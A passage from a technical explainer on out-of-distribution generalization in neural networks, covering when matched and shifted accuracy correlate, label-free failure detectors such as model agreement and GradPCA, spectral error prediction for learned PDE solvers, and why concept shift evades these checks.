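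This explanation fails when the shift changes the shape of the covariance. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. Noise of equal variance in all directions gave an R² of 0.44, while noise of similar size with the same covariance as the images gave 0.93. We would expect such a difference from the theory of linear kernel regression. If the test covariance is a multiple of the training covariance, O is the same multiple of the identity, and the shift multiplies every model's error by the same factor. Equal noise in all directions amplifies the weak modes most, so its effect on a model's error depends on how well the model has learned those modes. The theory matches the experiment only approximately, because noise changes an image without changing its label.

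The pattern did not hold at all for tissue slides from a new hospital in the Camelyon17 dataset. Models with a matched accuracy of 95% had shifted accuracies ranging from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) used the same data and retrained only the last layer of ten pretrained networks, with different random seeds and for between one and ten epochs (passes through the data). Among versions of the same pretrained network, those with higher matched accuracy tended to have lower shifted accuracy. The trend was clearer when they added a penalty that pushed the classifiers to rely on different features. It disappeared when they pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions trained for ten epochs, which may explain why earlier studies missed it. They also found inverse relations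 to some extent in four of five other datasets.

Since the features were frozen, an inverse relation does not require feature learning. Kernel regression can produce one too. In the earlier example where the test inputs vary only a quarter as much along the target's direction, lowering the ridge from 1.8 to 0.01 reduces the matched error from 0.75 to 0.51 but raises the shifted error from 0.22 to 0.31. The straight line therefore appears only for certain shifts and certain ways of varying the model.

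Label noise can also reverse the usual positive relation between matched and shifted accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), the digits' colours partly predict the labels in training but are less informative in testing. When networks fitted noisy labels completely, those with higher matched accuracy tended to have lower shifted accuracy. The positive relation returned when the labels were clean, or when training stopped before the networks had fitted the noise.

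The newest evidence shows that a positive correlation between matched and shifted accuracy can hide a negative one on a subset of the test images. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched for such subsets. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total. For wildlife photographs from a new camera, it was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on 1,000 images, about 16%. If a model with higher matched accuracy scores one point lower on 77% of the shifted images and ten points higher on the rest, its overall shifted accuracy is still about 1.5 points higher.

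Because the search looked for the worst subsets, these figures do not describe a typical group of test images. Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlations on models they had not used to choose the images, so the reversal is not just an artefact of the search. It persisted, at a different strength, when the two sets of models had different architectures. Random subsets kept the positive relation, and the most frequently misclassified images showed almost no relation. The size of the effect varied between datasets. In a set of drawings and photographs of objects, the largest clearly reversed subset was only about 6% to 8% of the images. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that benchmarks with a clean line lack the harmful shifts in shortcuts that they are supposed to test.

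A good matched score shows that a model is usually right on inputs like those in training. If the density ratio is known to be at most B, the error rate after the shift is at most B times the matched error rate, so a 5% error rate can rise to at most 15% when B = 3. Beyond that, the matched score is useful for choosing between models only when the matched and shifted scores of similar models have already fallen close to a line on a similar shift. Even then, it predicts overall accuracy and may be misleading about accuracy on a large group of inputs.

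### Warnings that need no test labels

A user with unlabelled test inputs can compare the predictions of several networks and treat disagreement as a sign of error. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that agreement ranked models' accuracies very well on two shifted image datasets, with rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979, even though the calibration assumption behind the method failed on both. But networks that rely on the same shortcut agree with each other even when they are wrong. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that agreement systematically overestimates shifted accuracy when the training data contain such shortcuts.

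Another approach uses the structure that training gives the tangent kernel. In a well-trained classifier, images of the same class have similar gradients, so most gradients lie near a few directions. Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, turn this into a detector:

1. Average the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters over the training images in each class.
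2. Subtract the overall mean and find the principal components of these class averages.
3. For a new input, compute the gradient, subtract the same mean and measure the fraction of its length that lies along the leading components.
4. Flag the input if this score is below a threshold.

Inner products of gradients are values of the tangent kernel. If we ignore the subtraction of the mean, the square of the score is therefore approximately the sum of η_ρφ_ρ(x)² over the leading modes, divided by K(x, x). A low score means that weak modes, which the regression has usually learned least well, make up much of K(x, x). The score does not estimate the error, because it does not use the target coefficients or the residuals.

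Across six benchmarks based on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, GradPCA had the highest average detection score of the methods compared and ranked in the top three in nearly every setting. Like other detectors that rely on regular structure in the features, it did best on networks pretrained on large general datasets. Detectors that rely on unusual behaviour, such as low confidence, were more competitive on networks trained from scratch. Seleznova and colleagues point out that no detector can be best for every possible shift.

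GradPCA can miss a failure because its score measures how much of the gradient lies along the familiar direction, but not whether it points the right way. In the pixel example, the score for an image with a yellow pixel is |w₁ − w₂|/(w₁ + w₂). This is 0.82 both when w₁ is ten times w₂, where the model classifies the image correctly, and when w₂ is ten times w₁, where it gets every such image wrong.

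Results for other detectors also suggest treating detection and accuracy separately. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 image models and found that average detection performance rose with matched accuracy up to about 76% and then fell. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) examined whether, among 50 networks trained on radar images, those that classified more test inputs as familiar were also more accurate. The correlation was significant on only one of four datasets, and even there it was between 0.30 and 0.36.

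Predicting the size of the error requires more knowledge of the problem. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*, do this for learned solvers of the Poisson equation, which gives, for example, the electric potential produced by a distribution of charge. In the equation's own eigenfunctions, the exact solver divides the input's coefficient f_i by an eigenvalue λ_i. The learned solver multiplies it by h(λ_i) instead, so the squared error in the solution's gradient is exactly

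Σ λ_i (1/λ_i − h(λ_i))² f_i²

Each term in the sum multiplies the model's error on a mode by the amount of that mode in the test inputs, as in kernel regression with a diagonal O. Computing the sum doesn't require test examples with known answers.

Dong and Cheng trained the solver on low-frequency inputs and calculated a typical error per unit of input from the training frequencies alone. When test inputs had a different mix of only those frequencies, the error predicted from each input's mix had a correlation of 1.000 with the actual error. This checks the arithmetic more than it tests a hypothesis, because the prediction is then identical to the exact formula. The test with higher frequencies is more informative. There, the error had a correlation of only 0.314 with measures of the solver's average or worst mismatch within the training range, but 0.940 with the amount of input outside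 that range, so a user who monitored only the training frequencies would have missed most of the failure.

The method needs the true eigenvalues λ_i, and anyone who has these and the eigenfunctions can solve the equation directly, so it is more useful for checking a fast approximate solver than for problems where the right answer is unknown. Dong and Cheng tested it only on a periodic square grid with a fixed equation. If the material or the shape of the region changed, the old eigenvalues would no longer describe the correct solution, and the calculated error could stay small while the true error grew.

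### Worst cases, unknown inputs and changed labels

Even where the kernel describes a network well, the formula predicts only the average error. With labels of −1 and 1, an average squared error of 0.01 allows up to 1% of the predictions to have the wrong sign, and all of these mistakes could be about the same small group of patients. The formula also assumes that the test distribution does not depend on the particular trained model. Searching a trained model for inputs it gets wrong violates this assumption. Miller and colleagues note that their straight line can fail for the same reason, when an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift.

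The overlap matrix O must be computed from the inputs the model will be used on. A sample from one clinic does not give O for a clinic that opens later. For a fixed kernel, however, updating the error prediction requires only new unlabelled inputs and no retraining.

None of these label-free checks can detect a concept shift. Suppose a hospital revises its definition of an abnormal X-ray and 20% of the labels switch between −1 and 1. The images are the same as before, so O is still the identity, the GradPCA scores do not change, and the networks agree with each other as much as they did before. A model that was perfect under the old definition now has an average squared error of 0.8. Turnbull and Simon's version of the formula requires the new target coefficients, which can only be estimated using X-rays labelled under the new definition.
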